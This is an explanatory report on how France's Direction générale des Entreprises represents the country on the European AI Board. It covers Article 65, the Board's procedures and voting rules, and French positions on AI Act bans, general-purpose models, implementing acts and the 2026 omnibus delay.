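# France's Direction générale des Entreprises on the European AI Board and its work with the EU AI Office

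## Who speaks for France on the AI Board

The European Artificial Intelligence Board (AI Board) is an advisory body with one representative from each European Union (EU) member state. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, established the board. The Direction générale des Entreprises (DGE), the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise policy, holds France's seat.

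*Avis n° 2025-1765* (2025), an opinion by the French telecoms regulator Arcep on a draft law, briefly describes the Act. The Act regulates AI as a product, and a company's duties grow with the risk its system poses. It bans some uses, such as social scoring. A system counts as high-risk if it is a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, or a safety component of one, or if it serves a listed purpose, such as keeping a water or electricity supply safe. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), such as large language models, which can perform many tasks and go into many products. In 2026 the AI omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act and postponed some of the high-risk duties.

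National authorities supervise most AI systems. Each member state must name at least one notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify products, and a market surveillance authority, which checks what is on sale (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models and leads the Act's implementation at EU level (European Commission, 2024). It also runs the Board's secretariat.

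The Board advises on the European Commission's guidelines and on draft delegated and implementing acts, the binding measures that fill in a law's details. It also helps national authorities apply the Act consistently. The Commission says the Board's remit extends well beyond regulation to AI innovation policy, international partnerships and European competitiveness. It lists ten meeting dates for the Board, from 10 September 2024 to 18 November 2026.

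The DGE's main job is to help businesses develop. It has 674 staff at headquarters and 409 in the regions, according to its *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026), and its work ranges from steel tariffs and satellites to village shops. It promotes AI among French firms through the "Osez l'IA" plan of July 2025, and runs INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, jointly with the government's defence and security secretariat. It also helps apply the AI Act in France.

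### What Article 65 requires

Article 65 of the Act sets the terms of the seat. The European Commission's *Article 65* page carries the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, with no marked change from the omnibus. Each state designates its representative for three years and may renew the term once. The state must ensure that this representative:

- has the "relevant competences and powers" at home to contribute to the Board's tasks;
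- is the single contact point for the Board and, where the state sees a need, for stakeholders as well;
- has the power to promote consistency and coordination among the national authorities that apply the Act, including by collecting data and information.

If terms are counted from the Board's first meeting, a first term would end in September 2027 and a second in 2030. A new representative could come from the same directorate.

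Article 65 does not require France's representative to come from a regulator or be independent of government, so an official on the AI Board can take instructions from a minister. The article does require objectivity and impartiality, but that duty concerns how the Board organises and runs its work. In data protection, by contrast, France's member of the European Data Protection Board is the CNIL, an independent authority, as *Gouvernance et coordination des instances nationales de régulation du numérique*, a French government report written in 2023, notes.

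Several of these requirements appeared in one of the compromise versions of the AI Act that France drafted in the first half of 2022. France wrote them because it held the rotating presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. Agence Europe's *French Presidency details structure and powers of future European Artificial Intelligence Committee* covers the version that a Council working party discussed on 10 May 2022. The aim was a stronger, more autonomous body. Representatives would serve three-year terms, renewable once, have "the relevant competences and powers", and act as their state's single point of contact. The body could create permanent or temporary sub-groups and would advise the Commission on delegated and implementing acts. National representatives would also select eight independent experts for three-year terms.

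Article 65 omits the experts but keeps most of the 2022 draft's other provisions on the Board, some of them word for word. As for autonomy, a national representative chairs the Board (Poland's did in March 2025, according to the European Commission's minutes), and the AI Office attends without a vote. But the AI Office convenes the meetings at the chair's request and prepares the agenda, which gives it a fair amount of influence for a secretariat. The 2022 draft doesn't necessarily show what France itself wanted, because a presidency looks for wording that enough governments can accept.

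### The DGE at the first meeting

The European Commission's *Attendance List* (2024) for the meeting of 10 September 2024 shows only the Direction générale des entreprises for France. Ten states sent two or more bodies. Germany, Spain, Greece, Latvia and Cyprus each also sent their permanent representation, which is a member state's diplomatic mission to the EU in Brussels. Belgium and Hungary each sent a ministry and a digital agency, and Italy sent its digital agency and its cybersecurity agency.

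France was among the 17 of the 27 states that sent only one body. It sent an economic department, and Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, Belgium, Estonia, Hungary, Lithuania and Malta also sent their economy or enterprise ministries. Spain sent its AI supervision agency, the only specialised AI supervisor present, and no state sent its data protection authority.

The list covers only the first meeting and includes institutions rather than individuals, so it does not identify the official who sat for France or any alternate. According to the DGE, Thomas Courbe heads the directorate and Alexis Bacot directs its AI project, but their posts are not evidence that either of them sits on the Board. The European Commission refers readers to its register of expert groups for the participants and minutes of each meeting.

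### Two directorates in one ministry

On 9 September 2025 the DGE published a draft scheme for supervising AI in France. *EU AI Act Implementation*, an analysis on the academic site AI-Regulation.com, describes two coordinating bodies at the top of the scheme. The DGE coordinates strategy, and the DGCCRF, the same ministry's directorate for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control, coordinates day-to-day operations. Seventeen authorities would carry out the supervision, subject to a law that Parliament had yet to pass.

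The two directorates hold titles that are easy to confuse, partly because EU law uses nearly the same words for different jobs.

| Role | Legal basis | What the holder does | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative on the AI Board | AI Act, Article 65 | Speaks for France and is the Board's contact point | DGE |
| Single liaison office | Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, Article 10 | Presents the coordinated position of French market surveillance authorities | DGE |
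| Single point of contact | AI Act, Article 70(2) | Answers to the public, other states and the Commission on the Act | DGCCRF |
| Member of the market surveillance sub-group | AI Act, Article 65(6) | Works with the other states' authorities on supervision | DGCCRF |

The DGE could hardly have kept all four. The single point of contact has to be a market surveillance authority, as the European Parliamentary Research Service points out, and the DGE supervises no AI systems under the French scheme. Mondaq's *AI regulation distribution of responsibilities between French national authorities* links the DGCCRF's designation as single point of contact to its operational role. The sub-group seat followed from that designation, because the AI Office had asked in the European Commission's *Member States’ nominations for ‘Phase III’ AI Board sub-groups* (2025), a letter of 28 July 2025, that each state's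 member of the market surveillance sub-group come from its single point of contact. Six weeks later the French scheme gave the DGCCRF both roles.

So one directorate speaks for France in the full Board and another in the sub-group where supervisors compare cases. This could cause problems if the two interpret the Act differently. Goodwin's *French Governance of the European Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025), a law firm's briefing, raises the same risk for the whole French scheme, with its many sectoral authorities. The risk is probably smaller between the DGE and the DGCCRF, because both belong to the economy ministry and one minister can settle a dispute.

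*EU AI Act Implementation* still lists the DGE as the "expected" representative in early 2026, more than a year after the directorate took its seat at the Board's first meeting. That caution makes sense for the rest of the scheme, which needed legislation, but less so for the seat, because Article 65 lets each member state designate its representative without first passing a law.

### How a French position takes shape

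Sources document who represents France on the AI Board much better than how that person's instructions are decided. The evidence on the instructions comes mostly from related work, such as negotiations in the Council, and only partly applies to the Board.

Within the government, the DGE starts with a large advantage in expertise. It ran the French side of the AI Act negotiations, according to *Gouvernance et coordination*. Since 2020 it had also led a task force on online platforms, which pooled the knowledge of ministries and independent authorities and helped to form French positions. The same method would transfer easily to AI. In February 2025 the DGE started a wider network of digital regulators. The 2023 report had proposed this network, with AI as a possible subject for its working groups, but in 2025 the network worked mainly on protecting minors online. That summer, the DGE's director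 general asked Arcep for an opinion on the draft provisions of the national bill for the AI Act.

For EU business in general, the General Secretariat for European Affairs (SGAE), which answers to the prime minister, settles a common position among the ministries, and the permanent representation defends it in the Council. Both were involved in the AI omnibus. *L'omnibus numérique européen*, a Senate report (Morin-Desailly and Daniel, 2026), lists four SGAE officials and three advisers from the permanent representation among the people heard, but nobody from the DGE. The omnibus was a law under negotiation in the Council, however, so the list is no evidence that the SGAE also clears what the DGE says in the Board. A reasonable guess is that it does so on contested questions, since otherwise a French official in the Board might contradict a French diplomat in the Council.

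The permanent representation has a documented part in Board business. The European Commission addressed its July 2025 request for sub-group members to the member states' permanent representatives, so at least the request for names went through diplomatic channels. Passing on such a request does not show that the representation decides France's position.

Anne Le Hénanff appeared at an Assemblée nationale hearing in early 2026 as minister delegate for AI and digital affairs, attached to the economy minister. The DGE also serves the economy minister, so a digital minister can influence France's position on a Board agenda item without going outside the ministry. It is unclear from the hearing whether ministers approve the brief for ordinary Board meetings.

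The AI and Digital Council, a French advisory body with no connection to the Council of the EU, has an explicit mandate to contribute to France's positions in Europe. It has two co-chairs and 15 members: eight experts, four members of parliament and three representatives of other advisory bodies. It meets at least three times a year. According to the council's *The AI and Digital Council*, it gives its opinions in complete independence, but it is under the authority of the minister delegate and the DGE hosts its secretariat. The government may consult it on draft digital rules but does not have to. Its influence on any given Board meeting therefore depends on whether someone asks for its opinion or it has already published something useful.

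### The case for an industry directorate, and against

The first argument for the DGE is that the Board advises on innovation and competitiveness as well as on legal texts, so its members need to know the industry. *Gouvernance et coordination* argues that whoever applies the Act must understand its economic stakes as well as the ethical and legal ones, with economic development as the central aim. It adds that no French organisation has all the technical skills, so there is no natural lead regulator. The report is about supervision and does not pick an authority, so it does not endorse the DGE, but it does weaken any single regulator's claim to the seat.

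The DGE considers the Act compatible with its own mission. It calls the Act a strategic asset because the rules build trust in AI products from the European market and give companies legal certainty. *Maitriser le numerique pour rester souverains* (Courbe, 2026) sets out the wider policy of controlling critical technologies, spreading AI through the economy, and preferring European suppliers. On this view, good rules are part of industrial policy, and the people who run industrial policy should help write them.

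The objection to such an arrangement is that rights come second. Morin-Desailly and Daniel give the reasoning for it in criticising the omnibus, though they do not discuss the DGE's seat. They accept an assertive industrial policy but oppose loosening protections in its name, above all to allow AI systems wider use of sensitive personal data. They also warn against rewriting rules in haste under lobbying from the large platforms. The same concern applies to the DGE because of its incentives. Its annual report lists €109 billion in announced AI investments and presents it as a success that 26% of small firms now use AI. A directorate that measures its work this way has reasons to prefer light obligations, even if its officials take rights seriously.

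The French scheme partly supports the objection. The CNIL would oversee 15 kinds of AI use, more than any other authority, yet it has neither the Board seat nor the sub-group seat. Article 65 offers modest remedies. The Board may invite other national authorities case by case, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, attends as an observer. Otherwise, the CNIL's concerns reach the Board only if the DGE chooses to pass them on. If the objection is right, it applies to a third of the Board and not just to France, since nine of the 27 delegations at the first meeting came from economy or enterprise ministries.

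## How a member state can change guidelines, codes and implementing acts

Guidelines, codes of practice and implementing acts fill in the detail of the AI Act. The Commission adopts guidelines alone, assesses codes of practice alongside the AI Board, and has to put implementing acts to a vote of member states. A government therefore has the least formal power over guidelines and the most over implementing acts. Changing the Act itself requires another law, such as the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

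### Guidelines

Guidelines set out how the Commission interprets the Act. They do not bind companies or courts, but they are the best indication a company has of how the Commission will apply the rules. The Board can advise on a draft, but the Commission does not have to follow its advice.

A government can still ask for guidance on a subject, comment on a draft through the Board, or persuade other members to adopt a formal opinion. The Board can issue an opinion without a request from the Commission.

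The minutes of the Board's third meeting, on 24 March 2025, are better evidence that governments can get guidance started than that they can change its wording (European Commission, *AI Board meeting*, 2025). Several members asked for guidance on the rules for notifying authorities and certification bodies, and members also wanted a more coordinated approach to penalties. The AI Office agreed to work on guidance for both. Several members also wanted the Commission to consult member states more and give them longer to reply. The AI Office scheduled two technical briefings, but the minutes record no promise of longer deadlines.

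### Codes of practice

A code of practice is voluntary. Independent experts write it, and companies that follow it can use it to show that they meet certain duties under the Act. Member states comment on the drafts. The Commission and the Board then each assess whether the final code is adequate.

The code on marking and labelling AI-generated content went through all these steps. As drafting began, the AI Office asked governments, in a letter of 24 September 2025, to nominate members for a new Board sub-group (European Commission, *Member States' nominations AI Board sub-group on transparency*, 2025). On 20 March 2026 the chairs and vice-chairs of the expert working groups presented the second draft to the Board and took questions. According to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026), the draft drew on written feedback from hundreds of participants and on contributions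 that member states had submitted through the Board. On 9 July the Commission and the Board confirmed that the code was adequate.

The Board's assessment is separate from the Commission's opinion, so members have a real decision to make, but they make it very late. The transparency rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, as The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026) notes, only 24 days after the Board's assessment. The Commission and the Board confirmed the code on general-purpose models on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties it covers took effect. A government that disliked either code at that stage would have had to argue for leaving companies without one just as the rules came in. Its comments probably had more effect while the experts were still drafting, even though they then competed with many others.

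### Implementing acts

Implementing acts are binding. The AI Act lets the Commission adopt them on specific matters, such as setting up the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The Board may discuss a draft, but the AI Act committee, which is legally separate, votes on it. Under Article 98 of the AI Act, the committee follows Article 5 of Regulation (EU) No 182/2011, the general law on how member states control the Commission's adoption of implementing acts.

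A Commission official chairs the committee and has no vote. Until the committee gives its opinion, any member state can suggest amendments, and the chair has to look for a solution with the widest possible support. The vote can then end in one of three ways:

- If a qualified majority supports the draft, the Commission adopts it.
- If a qualified majority opposes the draft, the Commission may not adopt it as it stands. It can offer an amended version or go to an appeal committee.
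- If there is no qualified majority either way, the committee gives no opinion, and the Commission may usually adopt the draft anyway. It may not do so if a simple majority of member states opposes the draft, or in a few fields that include the protection of human health and safety.

A blocking minority therefore denies the Commission the committee's approval, but often leaves it free to go ahead. Because overriding a large group of governments is awkward for the Commission, a state with enough allies to block still has a good bargaining position before the vote.

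### The Board's rules of procedure

The Board works under different rules from the committee. Under the *Rules of Procedure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board* (2024), which date from the Board's first meeting, the AI Office drafts the agenda in consultation with the chair. Any member can suggest an item. If at least three member states make a reasoned request, the AI Office "should" add the item, which is slightly short of an obligation. France therefore needs two partners to be fairly sure of a place on the draft agenda. Members can also change the agenda at the start of the meeting.

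The AI Office sends documents at least seven days ahead, or three in urgent cases if the chair agrees. That gives the directorate little time if it needs to consult other ministries and some of the 17 authorities in the French scheme. The representative can bring national experts, but the AI Office may limit each delegation to two people at an in-person meeting, and online delegations are normally limited to four. An official from the CNIL or the DGCCRF could take one of those places.

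At the meeting, the Board first tries to reach consensus, and the chair can declare the text adopted if nobody objects. Any member can insist on a formal vote. Members can make statements before a vote, which the Board has to take into account when it finalises the document. Each state has one vote, and the text needs a simple majority of all members, or 14 of 27, so France could prevent consensus by objecting but could not block the text alone.

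The Board can also decide in writing. Members then have at least five working days to vote, and silence counts as agreement. Not voting therefore helps a text's supporters, whereas at a meeting, where a text needs 14 actual votes, it in effect helps the opponents. In a written vote, opponents have to get 14 governments to reply. Fourteen members can also end the written procedure and have the question taken up at a meeting.

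### The review that began in 2025

At the March 2025 meeting, a representative not named in the minutes proposed a sub-group to review these rules, and the Board agreed by consensus. In October, Austria proposed a major overhaul, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission's influence in AI regulatory body facing challenge* (2025) for MLex, a regulatory news service. The plan would have clarified the AI Office's role, changed the procedures for meetings and decisions, and shifted power from the Commission to an elected chair.

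By early November the Board seemed to be heading for reform in stages, with the length of the chair's term still undecided (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU AI regulators' body set for staged reform*). Three weeks later the plan had stalled, and Bertuzzi expected Cyprus to take the chair under the old rotation (2025, *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026*). Cyprus did, and Ireland followed. Article 65, as published by the European Commission, requires a two-thirds majority for the rules of procedure. That is 18 votes, so ten states can block a change, which may have contributed to the delay.

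The Board finally endorsed new rules on 18 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), members will elect the chair for two years, and the new rules will first apply at the next meeting, which the Commission expects in early March. The announcement describes only the change to the chair, so the Board may also have changed its deadlines, voting rules or practice on minutes. The 2024 provisions are therefore a reliable guide to the first ten meetings but not necessarily to the eleventh.

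The 2024 rules give the chair a say over the agenda, urgent deadlines and the use of written votes. If the chair keeps these powers under the new model, an elected chair will have two years to use them instead of six months, and France could compete for the post.

### The sub-groups

Much of the technical discussion takes place in sub-groups before a text reaches the full Board. Under the 2024 rules, the AI Office chairs all the sub-groups, though members may elect one of their own as co-chair. The Office also proposes each group's terms of reference, in consultation with the Board's chair, and provides the secretariat. The Commission therefore has more control in the sub-groups than in the full Board, where a national representative is the chair.

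Each state chooses its own members, so France can send specialists from outside the DGE, as with the DGCCRF's seat on market surveillance.

The AI Office planned the groups in phases. The Board adopted the first terms of reference in December 2024, according to the European Commission's *Second meeting of the AI Board* (2024), and a second batch in March 2025. The two standing groups, for market surveillance authorities and notifying authorities, belong to the third phase. Other groups deal with general-purpose models, technical standards, medical devices and regulatory sandboxes, which are schemes for testing AI systems under a regulator's supervision.

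The work on standards is the clearest example of how member states contribute their views. The sub-group surveyed the delegations on where the Act needs additional or clearer standards. According to the European Commission, each delegation consulted authorities, standards experts, industry, researchers and, where appropriate, civil society, then sent one consolidated answer. A French company that wanted to influence France's answer had to reach the French delegation before it replied. The sub-group turned the answers into a report, which the Board endorsed.

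### What France could and could not block

A member state's population matters a great deal in committee votes but not in votes on the Board. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) lists France's population for 2026 as 68,635,943, or 15.18% of the EU total. Germany has 18.47%, Italy 13.19%, Spain 10.86% and Poland 8.29%.

Approval in the committee requires 55% of the member states, or 15 of 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four or more states can block approval if they represent more than 35% of the population. Thirteen states of any size can also block it, because only 14 would be left. If fewer than four states vote against, the population requirement does not apply, as the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* explains. An abstention counts as a vote against.

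| States that vote against or abstain | Share of EU population | Can they prevent approval in the committee? |
|---|---|---|
| France | 15.18% | No |
| France and Germany | 33.65% | No |
| France, Germany and Italy | 46.84% | No, because there are only three |
| France, Germany, Italy and any fourth state | Over 46.84% | Yes |
| France, Italy, Spain and any fourth state | Over 39.23% | Yes |
| France, Spain and Poland | 34.33% | No |
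| France, Spain, Poland and a state with at least 0.68% | Over 35% | Yes |
| France and any 12 other states | Any | Yes |

France can't block approval alone or with only Germany. Even France, Germany and Italy together, with nearly half the EU's population, would lose to the other 24 states, but they could block it if Malta joined them. France doesn't need Germany, but without it a small coalition would need at least two of the other large states or several medium-sized ones.

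None of these groups could be sure of defeating a text on the Board, where 13 opponents would lose to 14 supporters. The five largest states together have 65.99% of the population but only five of the 27 votes, so France has to win over small states on the Board as much as large ones.

An ordinary implementing act might still go ahead even if France prevented the committee from approving it. To stop the act, France would need 13 other states to oppose the draft, and abstentions would no longer help.

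### Why outsiders see little

The AI Office has to publish the agenda, participants and minutes of European AI Board meetings, but it may redact the minutes to protect confidential discussions. The Board's 2024 rules call for minutes that are "meaningful and complete". The March 2025 minutes list the countries present but attribute comments to "AI Board members" or "several AI Board members", without linking any state to a position.

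At that same meeting, one member brought up the level of detail in the minutes. The Board agreed that a member who wants its position in the minutes must say so when it speaks. Members are therefore anonymous by default, and the lack of a French position in the minutes does not show that France said nothing or agreed with the others. The Commission names governments more readily when they present their own work. Its announcement of the December 2024 meeting, for example, credits Austria and Norway with presentations on AI literacy.

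Under the confidentiality rule, members, Commission staff, invited experts and observers may not disclose information they acquire or exchange in Board or sub-group meetings. This is subject to Article 78 of the AI Act, which protects trade secrets, investigations and national security, among other things. The rule does not clearly prevent a government from publishing its own position, but a cautious official could easily read it that way. The European Parliament also has limited access to information about the Board's work. In March 2025 the secretariats of its internal market and civil liberties committees asked for observer status, and the Board postponed its decision so that it could analyse the request further.

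People outside the Board can request documents it holds under Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001, which gives EU citizens and residents a right of access to documents of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The institution normally has 15 working days to reply. It can refuse on several grounds, including that release would seriously harm a decision it has yet to take, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A member state can also ask the institution to get its agreement before releasing a document the state wrote, so the French government could object to the release of its own comments. Even so, a request for France's written comments on a named draft is more likely to reveal its position than a request for fuller minutes, which may not exist.

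## What France argued on prohibited practices, general-purpose models and implementing acts

Most of the evidence on French positions comes from Council negotiations, and some from ministers' speeches. The Commission's published accounts of the Board's discussions on prohibited practices and general-purpose models attribute no position to France. The DGE may have told the Board much the same as French diplomats told the Council, but Council documents can't prove it.

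### Police, security and the original bans

Article 5 of the AI Act bans, among other things, emotion recognition at work and in schools, using biometric data to infer people's religion or political opinions, and most real-time facial recognition by police in public places. In the Council negotiations of 2022 and 2023, governments argued over how far these bans should apply to police and security services.

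France wanted wide exceptions. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, an investigation for the journalism group Investigate Europe, drew on more than 100 documents from meetings of the member states' ambassadors. They found three clear French positions, all from the Council negotiations:

- **National security.** On 18 November 2022 France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". France wanted the exemption to cover any authority acting for national security, and not just the military.
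- **Biometric categorisation.** On 24 November 2023 France wrote that police should still be able to search for someone by a sign of religious or political belief, such as a badge, if that person was involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk.
- **Real-time facial recognition.** In late November 2023 France and six other states asked for a wider range of crimes in which police could use it.

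France got most of this in the final Act. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of body uses them. The ban on biometric categorisation has an exception for police. Police can also use real-time facial recognition to investigate 16 listed crimes when strictly necessary, although several states had wanted dozens more crimes on the list.

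The evidence on emotion recognition is weaker. Maggiore and colleagues say French lobbying is part of the reason the ban on emotion recognition doesn't cover police and border authorities, but the ambassador they quote is Denmark's, and they say the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia took a similar position.

Eight other states backed France's position on national security at a later meeting. *Differing Views on Prohibiting Biometric Surveillance in the EU AI Act* (2023), a note by the law firm Akin Gump, also lists France among the states seeking a national security exemption, so the evidence that France sought one does not come only from leaked documents.

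The French government did not answer the journalists' request for comment before publication, so its reasons have to come from the negotiating documents. These mention terrorism, extremism and, on 15 November 2023, the risk that companies would move to regions less concerned with fundamental rights. France also had a use for the technology at home, since in May 2023 its constitutional court had approved AI video surveillance for the Paris Olympics.

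Rights groups objected during the talks. ENAR's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (28 November 2023) warned that police AI already harms marginalised communities most and that the Council might deregulate some uses. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Maggiore and colleagues that the exemption conflicts with EU court rulings of 2020 and 2022, which require a narrow reading of national security and still bind private companies that help the state. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, expects less damage because a use that the Act exempts may still be illegal under national or constitutional law. He is right about the law, but relying on it gives people 27 different levels of protection, and someone usually has to bring a case first.

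### The guidelines of February 2025

The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices could not take back the exemptions France had won, because those are in the Act itself.

The Commission updated the Board on the guidelines at the Board's first meeting, on 10 September 2024 (Bertuzzi, 2024, *EU's AI Board meeting sheds light on scientific panel*). A public consultation ran from 13 November to 11 December (Digital Policy Alert, *Opened consultation on Commission's guidelines*). The Board discussed the guidelines on 10 December, one day before the consultation closed, so the Commission could not yet have shown members a full analysis of the replies. The Board approved the text in February 2025, the month the bans took effect.

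The AI Office planned a further online briefing on the guidelines for 28 April 2025, open to all the Board's sub-groups, according to the European Commission's minutes of the March meeting. The text was almost three months old by then, but a comment at the briefing could still influence how national authorities applied the guidelines, or a later revision. No French position on the guidelines is on record from any of these discussions.

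### The bans France proposed in 2026

A year later, France proposed adding two more prohibitions to Article 5, one on AI systems designed to generate or alter sexually explicit content without consent and one on systems designed to generate child sexual abuse material. The proposals appear in a Council working document of 5 March 2026, which compiles written comments from 21 member states on the AI omnibus. The comments were due by 26 February.

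France argued that existing law acts too late. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, stops major platforms from spreading child abuse material but does not stop anyone from generating it, and criminal law mostly punishes people after the harm. A ban in the AI Act would keep tools for generating such material off the market.

Spain had already proposed a ban and called it a red line. Its text covered systems that produce fake intimate images with harmful "effect", whatever their purpose, while France's covered only systems "designed to" produce such content. Spain was reacting to the images that started the debate, which came from Grok, a general-purpose chatbot. The French wording might not have covered Grok, because its maker could say that it never designed the chatbot to produce such images.

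Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported Spain's aim. Finland did not want new bans in the omnibus, because they could delay a law that companies needed before August 2026.

The Council's position of 13 March 2026 included a ban on both kinds of content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Design requirements for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The final law also bans non-consensual sexual content. Belgium welcomed the ban in a statement in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), describing it as covering systems "capable of" generating such content. If that description is accurate, the law goes further than France's draft.

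### General-purpose models: the paper of November 2023

On 18 November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper in the Council negotiations. It concerned foundation models, the term then in use for large models that other products build on. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* sets out what the three governments wanted:

- The Act would contain no rules for foundation models themselves, only for general-purpose AI systems and their uses.
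- Developers would follow a code of conduct and publish data sheets with information on their models, the results of bias studies and the intended uses.
- A European body would draw up guidelines.
- Sanctions would be possible only after repeated breaches of the code.

The paper called this "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as quoted in the Reuters report *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (Inquirer Technology, 2023).

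The three governments argued that the risk comes from how people use AI, not from the technology itself. A developer can't foresee every use of its model, and strict rules for models would be hardest on new European companies with small legal teams. France had an interest in protecting one such company, Mistral AI.

The argument is weakest on copyright. A developer copies books, articles and images when it trains a model, before any application exists, so rules on applications come too late for the people who own those works. According to Akin Gump, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, had named generative AI's use of copyrighted material that September as one of the two largest open issues. The argument also has a problem with safety, because a fault in a model carries over into every product that uses it, and a small company that builds on someone else's model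 can rarely inspect or repair it. Under the joint paper, a developer could also have had one serious failure without any sanction.

Parliament wanted binding rules in the Act and largely got them. All providers of general-purpose models have transparency and copyright duties, and providers of models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, also have safety and security duties. The three countries' preferred instrument remains in a smaller role, as the voluntary code of practice, but the duties apply whether or not companies sign it.

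### The code of practice of 2025

*AI Act* (Khayat, 2026) summarises the three chapters of the general-purpose code. Under the transparency chapter, companies agree to keep technical documentation up to date. Under the copyright chapter, they agree to respect rights holders' refusals to let them use a work, reduce the risk of infringing output and set up a complaints service. The safety chapter, the most demanding of the three, applies only to models with systemic risk and includes testing by people who deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

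The experts leading the work reported their progress to the Board in December 2024. In March 2025 members welcomed the changes in the third draft, and the AI Office scheduled a 3 April briefing on it for the Board and its sub-group on general-purpose models. The final code came out on 10 July. Eight days later Meta refused to sign it, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta also cited a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act.

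The Commission and the Board confirmed on 1 August 2025 that the code was adequate. The Commission's announcement gives no vote by country, and a simple majority was enough, so the Board's approval doesn't show that France was in favour. No French comment on the code is on record, whether about safety, copyright or the burden for companies such as Mistral.

The 2023 paper can't fill this gap, because France was then trying to keep binding duties out of the law. By 2025 the duties were law and the code was the easiest way to comply with them, so a government that had opposed the duties could reasonably support the code.

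### Implementing acts and the Board's opinions

France's 2026 comments in the Council are much clearer on who should control the details of the Act. The Commission had proposed to give up three of its powers to adopt implementing acts. One, in Article 56(6), lets it approve a code of practice for general-purpose models and give the code general validity across the EU. Another lets it do the same for codes on labelling AI-generated content, and the third concerns a template for the plans companies use to monitor high-risk systems after sale.

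France wanted to keep all three powers to adopt implementing acts. In the compiled comments, it argued that the committee procedure for these acts directly involves member states in decisions for which they bear most of the practical and budgetary consequences. It added that involving them early reduces conflicting interpretations and later revisions. The Commission had presented removing the powers as simplification, but France replied that keeping them was simpler.

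France had asked for self-regulation of general-purpose models in 2023, but it was now defending a power that the Commission could use to make a voluntary code generally valid. However, its stated reason was member states' control, and it did not ask the Commission to use the power.

France also wanted the Board to have more influence over delegated acts, which the Commission adopts without a committee vote. Under its proposal, the Commission would have had to take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion before changing the list of high-risk uses in Annex III or the codes that define which AI systems a certification body may assess. France argued that changes to the high-risk list affect citizens' rights, companies' costs and regulators' workloads. The Commission could still have disagreed with the Board, but the Board's opinion would have been harder to ignore, and the DGE would also have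 gained influence.

Far less is known about France's conduct in the AI Act committee. The Commission had appointed the scientific panel by June 2026, when it presented the panel to the Board, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*. Italy noted in February 2026 that the implementing act on regulatory sandboxes was not yet in force. The Board's announcements do not report the committee's votes, including France's votes on the panel, the sandboxes and the procedures for enforcement against model providers.

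### The delay to the high-risk rules

France's best-known position on the omnibus is its support for a 12-month freeze on the duties for high-risk AI systems, which minister Anne Le Hénanff expressed in November 2025 at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin. She said companies needed time to adapt and that a pause would avoid legal uncertainty, according to CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*. Germany had already called for a delay, and Sweden and Czechia had been doing so for months. Spain and the Netherlands objected that a delay would weaken safeguards before anyone had tried them.

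The request was consistent with France's earlier position. In February 2025, France had asked the EU to simplify procedures at its own AI summit, according to the headline of Agence Europe's *At Paris AI Summit, France calls on EU to “simplify procedures”*.

The practical case for a delay was fairly strong, because the technical standards companies needed were late. But governments had caused part of the problem. Many had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their supervisory authorities, and without those authorities the bodies that certify AI systems could not start work, according to an industry representative cited in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). France itself published its draft scheme only in September 2025. Three NGOs objected more broadly to the Commission's whole package of digital reforms. In a letter quoted in Newswav's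 *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules*, they said the changes went "far beyond mere simplification" and would deregulate core parts of the AI Act and of data protection law.

Under the Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025, the duties would have started 6 or 12 months after the Commission decided that standards or other support were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. In December the Council presidency asked governments whether they supported this mechanism, wanted a stronger role for the Board in it, or preferred fixed dates, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (2025). France's answer is not on record. The first collection of written comments that month, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus and Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2025), includes 14 states but not France.

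Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. According to Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes*, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The delay is therefore 16 months for stand-alone systems, four more than Le Hénanff had asked for, and 12 months for systems built into products.

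### Where France stood apart on the omnibus

France had less success with two other requests in the Council negotiations. The first concerned companies that conclude their AI system poses no significant risk even though its use is on the high-risk list. Under the original Act, these companies must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement. Only France explicitly agreed in a first round of comments, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*.

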